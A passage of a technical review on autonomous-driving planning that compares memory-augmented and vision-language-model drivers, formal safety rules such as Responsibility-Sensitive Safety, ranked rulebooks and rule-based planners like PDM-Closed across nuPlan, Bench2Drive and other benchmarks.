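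AD-Memo first learns from reference notes, then practises with its own. During practice, the recorded drive stays the same whatever path the model plans, but its notes carry over from step to step. A bad note can therefore harm later plans, and the reward has to reflect this. For a note written at step *j* of *n*, it is

(1/*n*)(*r*ⱼ + … + *r*ₙ) + 0.5*q*

where *r* measures the accuracy of the path at each step, and *q* is 1 if the model correctly answers a question about the drive at the end and 0 if it does not. The reward for a path covers only its own step, because in a replay the path cannot affect what comes next.

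The researchers trained two comparison models in the same way. One had no notes, and the other received its own past reasoning in place of notes. That reasoning was mostly about the car's actions and left out many nearby objects. The errors below are average distances from the human driver's path over 6.4 seconds.

| Model | Error, all-way stops | Correct answers, all-way stops | Error, general driving | Correct answers, general driving |
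|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 1.952 m | 35.3% | 1.883 m | 57.4% |
| Past reasoning | 1.906 m | 45.9% | 1.907 m | 56.9% |
| AD-Memo | 1.866 m | 51.7% | 1.864 m | 65.5% |

The comparison with past reasoning partly answers the filler objection, since both models received extra text and had trained to use it. AD-Memo's notes helped it answer questions much more than they helped it drive. They reduced the path error by 4% at all-way stops, where memory should matter most, and by 1% in general driving. The car rolled through stops in about 5% of cases with or without them. The second stage of training reduced the error at all-way stops by 0.23 metres even without notes, nearly three times as much as the notes did.

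Better notes might help more. Before the second stage of training, Yan and colleagues gave AD-Memo the reference notes instead of its own. At all-way stops, its error fell from 2.12 to 1.96 metres and its correct answers rose from 46% to 90%. In general driving, the reference notes did not reduce the error. All of these tests were open-loop, so they do not show whether AD-Memo would take its turn correctly if it were driving.

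The wording of notes can also mislead a model that reads them. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the last image of a drive and notes from earlier moments, and asked it questions. On one set of questions, it answered 62.6% correctly from the image alone and 67% with notes that tracked the same objects over time. With notes that described each moment separately, its accuracy fell to 60.4%. Those notes were three times as long. In one case, they repeated that the car had stopped, and the model wrongly concluded that the traffic light was red.

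## Does the general knowledge in vision-language models carry over to driving?

A vision-language model (VLM) could supplement a memory of past driving with knowledge from outside driving, because developers pretrain it on pictures and text about a wide range of subjects, including ostriches, fallen ladders and police hand signals. They then train it further on driving recordings. Many of the resulting systems drive fairly well, but few experiments isolate what the pretraining contributes.

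### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 plans a path in five steps:

1. An image encoder divides each camera image into small patches and converts them into tokens that the language model can process alongside words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. The language model receives these tokens, the car's recent movement and any navigation instruction.
3. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers.
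4. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, uses the language model's internal results to produce 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair gives the acceleration and the curvature of the path for a tenth of a second.
5. Equations of motion convert these numbers into positions. An acceleration of −2 metres per second squared, for instance, lowers the speed by 0.2 metres per second in each tenth of a second.

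The decoder uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in BevAD. During training, engineers mix each of the expert's numbers, *a*, with random noise, ε, and the network learns to output the difference *a* − ε. When driving, the decoder starts from noise and repeats a small update ten times:

new value = old value + 0.1 × network's output

If the right acceleration is −2 and the noise is 1, the difference is −3. Ten steps of −0.3 then take the value from 1 to −2.

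Other systems produce the path differently. EMMA, which Waymo presented in 2024, builds on Google's Gemini and writes the path's coordinates as text. SimLingo calculates the path from the language model's internal state, with or without writing text first. In ORION, the language model passes a special planning token to a separate network that generates the path.

### Driving or advising

A VLM can also guide another planner. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhan et al., 2025) describes three versions. In Senna, the VLM makes a decision and another model turns it into exact points on a path. In DriveVLM, the VLM produces a rough path that an end-to-end model refines. VERDI uses the VLM only during training, to teach its reasoning to a smaller network, so the car does not have to run the VLM.

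A VLM that only advises the planner can be slow, because the planner can keep updating the path while it waits. But the advice then describes the scene as it was a moment ago, and a short instruction leaves out detail, as do the compact results passed between modules. A VLM that drives directly can give the decoder much more information, but the car has to wait for it. Senna's average error on nuScenes is 0.43 metres and EMMA's is 0.32, but this doesn't show which approach is better, because open-loop scores are a poor measure of driving and the two systems receive different inputs.

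### Distances written as words

General VLMs are poor at locating things. NVIDIA asked models to draw boxes around the objects they mentioned, then scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. Alpamayo 2 Super, a large model trained for driving, scored 0.71 out of 1, while Qwen3-VL 32B, a general model of similar size, scored 0.17. NVIDIA used its own labels, which may have favoured its model, but the gap is very large. The boxes only mark positions in an image, and driving also requires judging distance and speed.

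Training a VLM to write coordinates as text can also make its predicted paths less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained the same small VLM on nuScenes in two ways. When it wrote coordinates as text, its average error was 3.24 metres, and 11.4% of its outputs were invalid because they had missing points or stray characters. When it produced coordinates directly as numbers, the error was 0.34 metres.

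Ordinary text training penalises a wrong token without regard to distance. If the correct coordinate is 20, then 21 and 30 each have one wrong digit, although one is out by a metre and the other by ten. Yang and colleagues instead treat each point *w*′ that the model predicts as the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution with a fixed width σ. The penalty for the true point *w* is then

constant + |*w* − *w*′|² / 2σ²

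so an error of ten metres costs a hundred times as much as an error of one metre. However, squared error can make a network average two good paths into a bad one, which flow matching avoids. When NVIDIA used flow matching in place of a decoder that produced the path token by token, the model's average distance between at-fault incidents rose from 0.59 to 1.27 km in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that recreates recorded streets.

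EMMA's low error shows that writing coordinates as text can work. But EMMA also receives the car's past movement, and AD-MLP, which uses little else, came even closer to the human driver's path on nuScenes.

### What written reasoning adds

*Alpamayo-R1* includes one of the better-controlled tests of reasoning. NVIDIA trained versions of the model on the same clips to produce a path alone, a path with short action labels such as "gentle decelerate", or a path with written reasoning. The table gives the average error in metres over about six seconds, for the best of six proposed paths. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

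| Test | Path only | With action labels | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips, 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary clips, 3 billion, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Difficult clips, 0.5 billion, route given | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasoning helped in every case. It helped most in difficult scenes, where it cut the error by about 13%. But action labels alone produced about half of that gain, and nearly three quarters of the gain for the larger model. The reasoning version also learned from extra information that people and another AI model had provided by marking what mattered in each clip. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better labels, which are a kind of driving data, rather than from general knowledge.

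The closed-loop evidence is weaker. In 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes, the model with reasoning left the road in 11% of cases, against 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points. The distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance was nearly the same for both models, at 0.86 and 0.87 km.

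Song and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from written reasoning. Their models already scored very well without it and had little room to improve, whereas NVIDIA selected clips that required a decision.

### When to stay silent

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, with and without its written text. The text clearly improved driving on 14.5% of routes (about 32) and made it worse on 23.6% (about 52). On the rest it made no clear difference. The pattern was similar when the text was shorter or in Chinese, and in a second model, CriticVLA.

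Without changing SimLingo, they then built a gate, a very small network that uses the model's internal state to choose, for each frame, whether to generate text. To train the gate, they ran about 400 other routes in both modes and labelled text as helpful on routes where it raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. On those routes, they also marked the stretches where driving differed most between the two modes.

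| When SimLingo writes text | Share of frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | Nearly 100% | 66.9% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 50% | 71.0% |
| On complex routes | 17% | 71.4% |
| When the gate selects it | 21% | 76.2% |

Turning the text off gained nearly three points, and using it only at the right moments gained almost seven more. A rule based on traffic, weather and the number of events did hardly better than chance at choosing those moments, so they were not simply the complicated ones. SimLingo reached only 71.6% with a gate trained for CriticVLA. Whether text helps therefore depends on the model as well as the scene, which fits poorly with the idea that language supplies common sense whenever a situation is unusual.

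The experiment removed the text only while the car was driving. SimLingo had still learned from language during training, so the result does not show what that training or the original pretraining contributed.

Ling and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive, another VLM-based driver, on recorded scenes from NAVSIM. It scored 84.1 with text, 86.0 without text and 87.0 with a gate. But ReCogDrive writes its path as words in the text mode, while a separate planner calculates the path in the mode without text. The lower score with text may therefore reflect the trouble with written coordinates more than any harm from reasoning.

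### From nuScenes to Delft and Oxford

If pretraining gives a model general knowledge of roads, the model should cope better in a new country. Yang and colleagues trained Max-V1 on nuScenes, then tested it without further training on recordings from Delft in the Netherlands and Oxford in England. Max-V1 receives one image from the front camera and no data on the car's speed. The table shows its average error over three seconds when training starts from different VLMs.

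| Starting model | nuScenes test set | Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.34 m | 0.54 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.27 m | 0.75 m |
| MiMo-VL, 7 billion | 0.26 m | 0.58 m |

The errors in Oxford were small but 1.6 to 2.8 times as large as on nuScenes. One version had an error of 0.85 metres in Delft, where cyclists are common and some streets lack clear markings. Yang and colleagues suspect that their most accurate model in Delft had learned to drive too fast for the narrow streets, although the shape of its paths was good.

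They credit pretrained knowledge for much of this, but they did not train a version without pretraining. The Oxford test was also easy, mostly driving forward and stopping. Errors normally grow with time, but the smallest model's error there was lower after two seconds than after one, so the sample may have been small or unusual. They ran each experiment once.

Max-V1's accuracy on nuScenes is hard to explain. Its best version was within 0.15 metres of the human driver after one second. A still image gives little indication of speed, and at 10 metres per second, misjudging the speed by 5% would put the model off by half a metre after one second. Overlap between the training and test streets might help the model recognise a place, but not judge the car's speed. The transfer results therefore need repeating, preferably in closed loop, before they count as strong evidence of general knowledge.

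### Rare situations without a language model

VLM-based driving systems have had some success on long-tail tests. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that Poutine, which combines written reasoning with reinforcement learning, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based driving. The result does not establish why Poutine won, because entrants differ in their data, training and networks.

More recent results on Fail2Drive are less favourable. BLUE's gate did little to reduce SimLingo's performance loss on the changed scenes. The table is from Ling and colleagues' comparison and includes three newer drivers without a language model.

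| Driver | Language model | Lidar | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | No | 79.3% | 55.0% | −23.1% |
| SimLingo with BLUE | Yes | No | 84.0% | 59.0% | −22.7% |
| BevAD | No | No | 83.3% | 68.7% | −12.2% |
| TFv6 | No | Yes | 93.3% | 70.7% | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | No | Yes | 95.0% | 75.0% | −16.0% |

BevAD is the most informative comparison. Without lidar, it did about as well as BLUE on familiar routes, and its performance fell only about half as much when the scenes changed. It has six cameras instead of one, so the language model is not the only difference. CARLA's rendered objects may also look unlike the photographs used in pretraining. Still, the drivers with a language model had no visible advantage on a test of situations where common sense should help.

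Ling and colleagues call BLUE the new state of the art on Bench2Drive, with a driving score of 90.6, but their Fail2Drive comparison lists higher Bench2Drive scores for TFv6 (95.0) and BridgeDrive (96.3).

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) raises a similar challenge. It reports that a camera-based network with 68 million parameters beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, which simulates real streets. KE:SAI, whose earlier work includes LEAD, trained the network on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, about 2% of the 80,000 hours used to train Alpamayo 1. Training took less than a day on one eight-GPU computer.

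KE:SAI attributes the result largely to a training order that discourages shortcuts:

1. The network first learns to detect and map its surroundings.
2. It then learns to plan with the car's speed as an input, but without points marking the route.
3. Finally, it receives up to three route points. The researchers drop each one with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing in 0.91³, or 75%, of the examples, and the network still has to drive by what the camera shows.

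About seven hours of the data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given the network an advantage there. The result shows that a small network can perform this well without a language model if its training deals with causal confusion. It does not show that pretraining is useless, because the systems compared differed in nearly every way.

A decisive test would be to train the same network twice on the same driving data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. The closest result so far comes from the NoCrash experiments, where ImageNet pretraining improved performance. This suggests that pretraining on images helps, but not that knowledge from text does, because ImageNet contains no text beyond its labels.

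### Ignored images and lost knowledge

Knowledge about fallen ladders doesn't help a driving model that makes little use of its camera images. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much Impromptu-VLA, a model with 3 billion parameters, relies on its camera input. The model receives one front-camera image and text describing the car's current state and its movement over the past three seconds. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, blurred it, deleted some of its tokens or shuffled the tokens' positions.

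Some of these changes barely affected the driving, while others, such as disturbing the layout of the scene, could seriously reduce safety. The effects also differed between nuScenes and NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages potential crashes. VAD relied on its speed reading in much the same way, so pretraining on images does not by itself prevent a VLM from using the ego-status shortcut.

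Driving training may also erase some of what a model learned before, though the evidence is mostly indirect. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about driving, GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model, scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.433. Alpamayo may have lost some general ability, or GPT-5.5 may just have been the stronger model to begin with. Yang and colleagues suspect that their larger models overfitted to nuScenes, which would explain why the smallest one did best in Oxford. SimLingo's descriptions of vehicles that were not there are also indirect evidence of such a loss.

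Other results show a gain from specialised training. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2 and Qwen3-VL 32B scored 72.2. But a test limited to driving questions cannot show whether a model has lost general knowledge, such as what an ostrich is. To find out, researchers would have to ask one model the same wide range of questions before and after its driving training.

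Developers take precautions to keep driving training from overwriting what a language model has learned. In Alpamayo-R1, training the trajectory decoder does not alter the language model's weights, though earlier stages of driving training do.

### From seconds to a tenth of a second

Delay has fallen greatly since DiLu. The last column shows how far a car moving at 24 metres per second travels during each delay.

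| System | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu (2023) | 5–10 s | 120–240 m |
| CriticVLA | 3.42 s | 82 m |
| SimLingo | 1.40 s | 34 m |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 0.55 s | 13 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 0.16–0.19 s | 4–5 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.10 s | 2 m |

These figures come from different computers. NVIDIA measured Alpamayo-R1 on a powerful workstation graphics card, while Alpamayo 2 Edge, the newest model in the family, runs on a computer designed for cars. The Alpamayo 2 Edge figure comes from an automatically generated summary of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). Delay also has causes other than language, since HiP-AD, which has no language model, took 0.80 seconds in the same comparison as SimLingo.

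Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds break down as follows:

- **Images and other input:** 20 milliseconds
- **Reasoning, 40 tokens:** 70 milliseconds
- **Path:** 9 milliseconds

Without reasoning, the total would be 29 milliseconds. If the model also wrote its path token by token, that step alone would take 222 milliseconds. Compressing the images helps too. One method reduced each image from 160 tokens to eight, and the path error fell slightly.

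Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2 billion parameters in its language model and, like BLUE, writes out its reasoning only when needed. This lowers the average delay but hardly changes the longest one, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge for BLUE. A car's designers have to plan for the longest delay, particularly if the system tends to write out its reasoning when something unusual happens.

### Larger models, practice and distillation

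Defenders of VLM-based driving reply that these are early faults, and that larger models, reinforcement learning and distillation (training a small model to copy a large one) will reduce them. Recent results support part of this claim.

Size helped at first. In NVIDIA's earlier tests, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the path error by 11%. The step up to Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion, achieved much less:

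| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, difficult clips | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score (higher is better) | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Driving questions (LingoQA) | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Reasoning about driving | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The larger model answers questions better, but its path error is only about 0.5% lower, and the difference in closed-loop driving is within the margin of error. If general knowledge grows with model size, little of the extra knowledge carried over to driving.

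Reinforcement learning has worked better, though the result depends on the reward. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, its reasoning improved, but its path error rose from 2.12 to 2.19 metres and its paths matched its written reasoning less often. Adding rewards for agreement and safety reduced the error to 1.94 metres and cut close encounters from 6.9% to 3.7%. NVIDIA reports that training Alpamayo 2 Edge in closed-loop simulation improved its driving in simulation by 48.9% over the best version without that training.

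These gains are real, but practice in simulation is a data-driven method, and Gigaflow learned in a similar way without a language model. A VLM can become a better driver through reinforcement learning without making more use of what it learned from books and photographs.

Distillation mainly addresses cost and delay. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that fit in a car, and on 1 December 2026 it presented Alpamayo 2 Edge as suitable for farm, construction and mining vehicles too. A small model can closely copy a large one's paths on the scenes used for distillation. But if those scenes leave out a rare situation, such as a truck with a loose load, the small model gets no example of how the large one would keep its distance, and the long-tail problem recurs.

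## What do written rules and structured knowledge add?

Engineers cannot easily check what a vision-language model knows about driving, or whether further training has erased it. They can avoid that uncertainty by writing the knowledge down themselves. Anyone can read a rule that the car must stop at a red light, and training cannot erase it. But someone has to write enough rules and connect them to a system that learns.

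### Four places to put a rule

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) lists laws of physics, databases of facts and common behaviour among the knowledge engineers can add to a learned model. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) focuses on traffic rules and on relations between objects, such as which lane a stop sign applies to. Road maps are another kind of written knowledge. Engineers can add all of these to a driving system through its training data, loss function or network structure, or through a check on its output.

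Rules enter the training data when a network learns to imitate a rule-based expert, as many CARLA driving models do with PDM-Lite. Changing one of the expert's rules changes what the network learns, and Zimmerlin and colleagues reduced pedestrian collisions this way. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest using their extended expert to record training data for situations that CARLA's standard scenarios lack, but they did not test whether networks trained on such data drive better.

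The loss function can penalise a path for breaking rules as well as for differing from the human one. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, do this with a diffusion planner that proposes several paths. Each path *k* gets a cost *A*ₖ, which grows with its distance from the human path and with problems such as leaving the lane or coming close to another vehicle. The path's weight in training is

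exp(−*A*ₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(−*A*ⱼ/η)

where η controls how strongly training favours the cheapest path. With η = 1, two paths that cost 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Training then adjusts the paths to reduce their rule costs, mostly for those with high weights. A collision either happens or does not, which gives training no direction to move in, so the researchers use a smooth measure of overlap instead.

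A reward can serve a similar purpose in reinforcement learning. In *Plan-R1* (2025), two imitation planners copied a human driver's speeding, while a planner fine-tuned with rule-based rewards kept to the speed limit. With either approach, the network learns only a preference for following the rule and may still break it in an unfamiliar scene.

Knowledge can also shape the network and its inputs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "this sign applies to that lane". Manas and Paschke report that SemanticFormer, a network that takes such a graph of road users, lanes and signs as input, improved existing path predictors by 4 to 5%. Building these graphs takes a lot of manual work, and they adapt poorly to unexpected events.

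After the network proposes its paths, ExecDiffuser rejects any that leave the drivable area or lead to an immediate collision with the predicted position of another road user. If it rejects them all, it uses a fixed fallback manoeuvre. This output check is deliberately narrow, and progress, comfort and smaller risks affect only the ranking of the paths that pass.

Some systems use logic to make the driving decision. In AUTO-DISCERN, which Manas and Paschke describe, neural networks interpret the sensor data, and a logic program applies driving rules to the result and produces a proof of why it chose a manoeuvre. This proof explains the decision faithfully, unlike the text that many language-model drivers generate, but it takes the perception network's output as given.

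### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to turn careful driving into mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye. They start from five common-sense rules:

1. Stay far enough back never to run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
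3. Do not insist on right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever that is possible without causing a different one.

For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind speeds up during its response time, then brakes at a moderate rate. The minimum gap that still prevents a collision is

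*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, *b*ᵣ is the least it will then brake, and *b*f is the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The rear car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres while responding and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

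When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so never hits the one in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than *b*f or drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars going the same way and for cars driving towards each other.

The proof depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 61.5 metres and the rear car is 5 metres too close. If engineers assume that the front car might stop instantly, the gap grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that each proof covers a restricted scenario, such as two vehicles in a single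 lane, and that the required responses can be harsh.

### When rules conflict

Waymo's school-bus failures show that a car can follow the wrong rule even when it has the right one. A rulebook addresses this by ranking the rules. Each rule scores a proposed path by how badly the path violates it, and the planner compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first. It considers a lower rule only if the paths tie on every rule above it.

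Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus and is blocking a priority vehicle. Waiting breaks the rule against blocking that vehicle, while driving on breaks the rule against passing the bus. If the school-bus rule ranks higher, the car waits. Waymo's repair in effect added this ranking.

Adding up penalties can give a different answer from ranking the rules. If the penalty is 5 for passing the bus, 3 for blocking a vehicle and 0.2 for each second of delay, waiting 20 seconds brings a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Passing the bus brings a penalty of only 5, so the car would drive past the children. With a ranking that puts the bus rule above the other two, the car would wait however long the delay.

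But a strict ranking can make a car behave absurdly. If "never cross a solid line" ranks above making progress, the car will wait behind a broken-down van until the van is moved. Engineers can leave some rules unranked, but then the planner needs another way to choose between them. Manas and Paschke describe logics that handle exceptions as well as conflicts, though these logics need a comprehensive set of rules and a lot of computation.

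Traffic rules also vary by place. Most American states allow a right turn on red, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. LLaDA, short for Large Language Driving Assistant, uses a language model to interpret the local driver's handbook and adapt driving instructions to local laws and customs. Manas and Paschke say it can do this without training on examples from the new region. That could save engineers from rewriting the rules for every city.

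However, a handbook is vague about distances and timing, and a language model can misread it or invent a rule. TR2MTL, another system in the survey, therefore uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the car must stop within three seconds of reaching the line". People or software can check the formula before a car uses it. Neither method helps with unfamiliar streets or badly lit pedestrians, which also cause problems in a new city.

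### Fifteen proposals and no training

Li and colleagues treat rule-driven driving as the first of three paradigms, which data-driven driving replaced. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a simple rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, beat the learned ones on nuPlan. It works in five steps:

1. Find a route on the map and take the centre line of its lanes.
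2. Predict that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. Draw up 15 proposals, using five target speeds up to the speed limit, each on the centre line or one metre to either side.
4. Simulate each proposal for four seconds and score it for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.
5. Choose the best, or brake hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

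The proposals set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

acceleration = *a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

The car's speed is *v*, its target speed *v*₀, the gap ahead *s* and the desired gap *s*\*. With *a* = 1 and δ = 4, a car travelling at half its target speed with a desired gap of 15 metres accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 metres per second squared when the gap ahead is 30 metres. When the gap is 15 metres, its acceleration is −0.06 metres per second squared, so it slows very slightly.

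The table shows closed-loop scores out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes.

| Planner | Method | Traffic that reacts | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 |
| IDM alone | Rules | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner | Imitation | 72 | 73 |

A version with an added network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. But the network changed only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the controller does not use, so it did not affect the driving. When Dauner and colleagues used a network to correct the whole path, the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

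The benchmark somewhat favored PDM-Closed, which chose paths using a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. The reactive traffic also follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, acknowledges that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with learned, more realistic drivers and found that rule-based planners no longer had this benefit. The IDM traffic cannot explain all of the original lead, though, because PDM-Closed was also 20 points ahead in recorded traffic.

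### Crash sites and lane changes

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and nuPlan seldom requires it. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) therefore introduces interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes. These are nuPlan recordings modified by adding roadworks, crashed or parked cars, and pedestrians who step into the road, or by moving the destination to another lane.

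PDM-Closed scored 42, compared with 25 for the two best learned planners. It never reached the goal lane in the 30 lane-change scenes, but still scored about 62 on those scenes for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

Hallgarten and colleagues then added a language model that received a written description of the scene once a second and chose whether to follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake or wait. PDM-Closed carried out the choice. The last two columns below cover only the lane-change scenes.

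| Planner | Overall score | Crash sites | Reached goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| With Llama-7B | 53 | 20 | 43% | 87% |
| With Llama-13B | 48 | 10 | 43% | 83% |
| With GPT-3.5 | 40 | 0 | 47% | 77% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 31 | 0 | 52% | 80% |

This is the kind of experiment needed to make the case for knowledge-driven driving, because it compares one planner with and without a language model, in closed loop and in unfamiliar scenes. The best version gained 11 points. However, the language model also allowed PDM-Closed to change lanes, and a hand-written lane-change rule reached the goal lane more often than any language model. There were only ten scenes of each type, so the score of 20 at crash sites may reflect just two or three successes.

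The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one, and GPT-3.5 lowered the overall score. The language models often got the car stuck by switching back and forth between overtaking and waiting. When they planned the path themselves, they scored only 16 to 22.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that planners were failing for lack of common sense. It extended PDM-Closed by hand so that it could change lanes and find a new path when the old one was blocked, among other things. This closed most of the gap to human drivers on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. Many of the failures had come from missing manoeuvres, which engineers could add without a language model or more data.

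### Who leads on nuPlan now?

Learned planners have since caught up in ordinary scenes. The scores in the table are for reactive traffic and come from several studies, so small differences mean little.

| Planner | Method | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | |
| CaRL, tuned version | Reinforcement learning | 93.1 | |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
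| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| ExecDiffuser | Imitation, with rules in training and selection | 87.1 | 74.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 |

*CaRL* (2025) reports the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both reactive and recorded traffic, and *TerraZero* has since surpassed Gigaflow. These leading planners were trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating people, but people wrote the rewards, so rules about collisions and progress still shaped what the planners learned. Planners trained only by imitation remain well behind in reactive traffic, and using rules to refine their paths raises their scores by about ten points. PDM-Closed is at a disadvantage on Test14-hard because the benchmark's creators chose scenes that PDM-Closed handles poorly.

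Rules also do well in rare situations, where their critics expect them to fail. In work zones reconstructed from dashcam videos, *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that the rule-based PDM-Closed beat purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, although it drove very conservatively. A version of PLUTO that combines learning with a rule-based safety mechanism did best. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), PDM-Closed scored 0.644 out of 1 in scenes likely to cause a collision, against 0.380 for PlanTF, an imitation planner, but even PDM-Closed had limited safety scores. On another set of scenes, adding a language model to IDM raised the score from 0.353 to 0.389, but a version told to prioritize stopping scored 0.309.

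*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared PDM with a self-play planner. PDM did better in routine driving, while the self-play planner did better in scenes with more interaction. However, the self-play planner caused many more collisions when the other cars were not copies of itself. A combination of the two did best in nearly all settings.

On interPlan, *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 57.25 for its own planner and 52.90 for Diffusion Planner, whereas Pei and colleagues measured 24.71 for Diffusion Planner and 38.35 for ExecDiffuser. The 28-point gap for Diffusion Planner must come mostly from differences in set-up, so these scores can't be used to rank planners across the studies.

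### Rules with imperfect perception

All of the nuPlan planners receive exact object positions and a detailed map. A real car's detections are imperfect, and some companies' designs don't use such a map. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested whether rules still work without these inputs. Look kept UniAD's learned perception, replaced only its planner with one of 16 textbook planners, and ran each in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images of real streets and inserts other cars.

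UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners did better and seven did worse. The best, which scored 41.8, searches for a path that the car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's speed and position using the predicted movements of other cars.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
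| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Steering towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, compared with 13 for the textbook planner. UniAD had often detected the car, so its planner had the information it needed. The textbook planner tries to avoid any stationary object detected in its path, a general principle that the learned drivers in Fail2Drive lacked. When other cars steered towards the planner's own car, the predictions were wrong and the rules did not help.

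The experiment also shows roughly how often perception or planning was at fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception. Look attributes those 31 crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be at fault.

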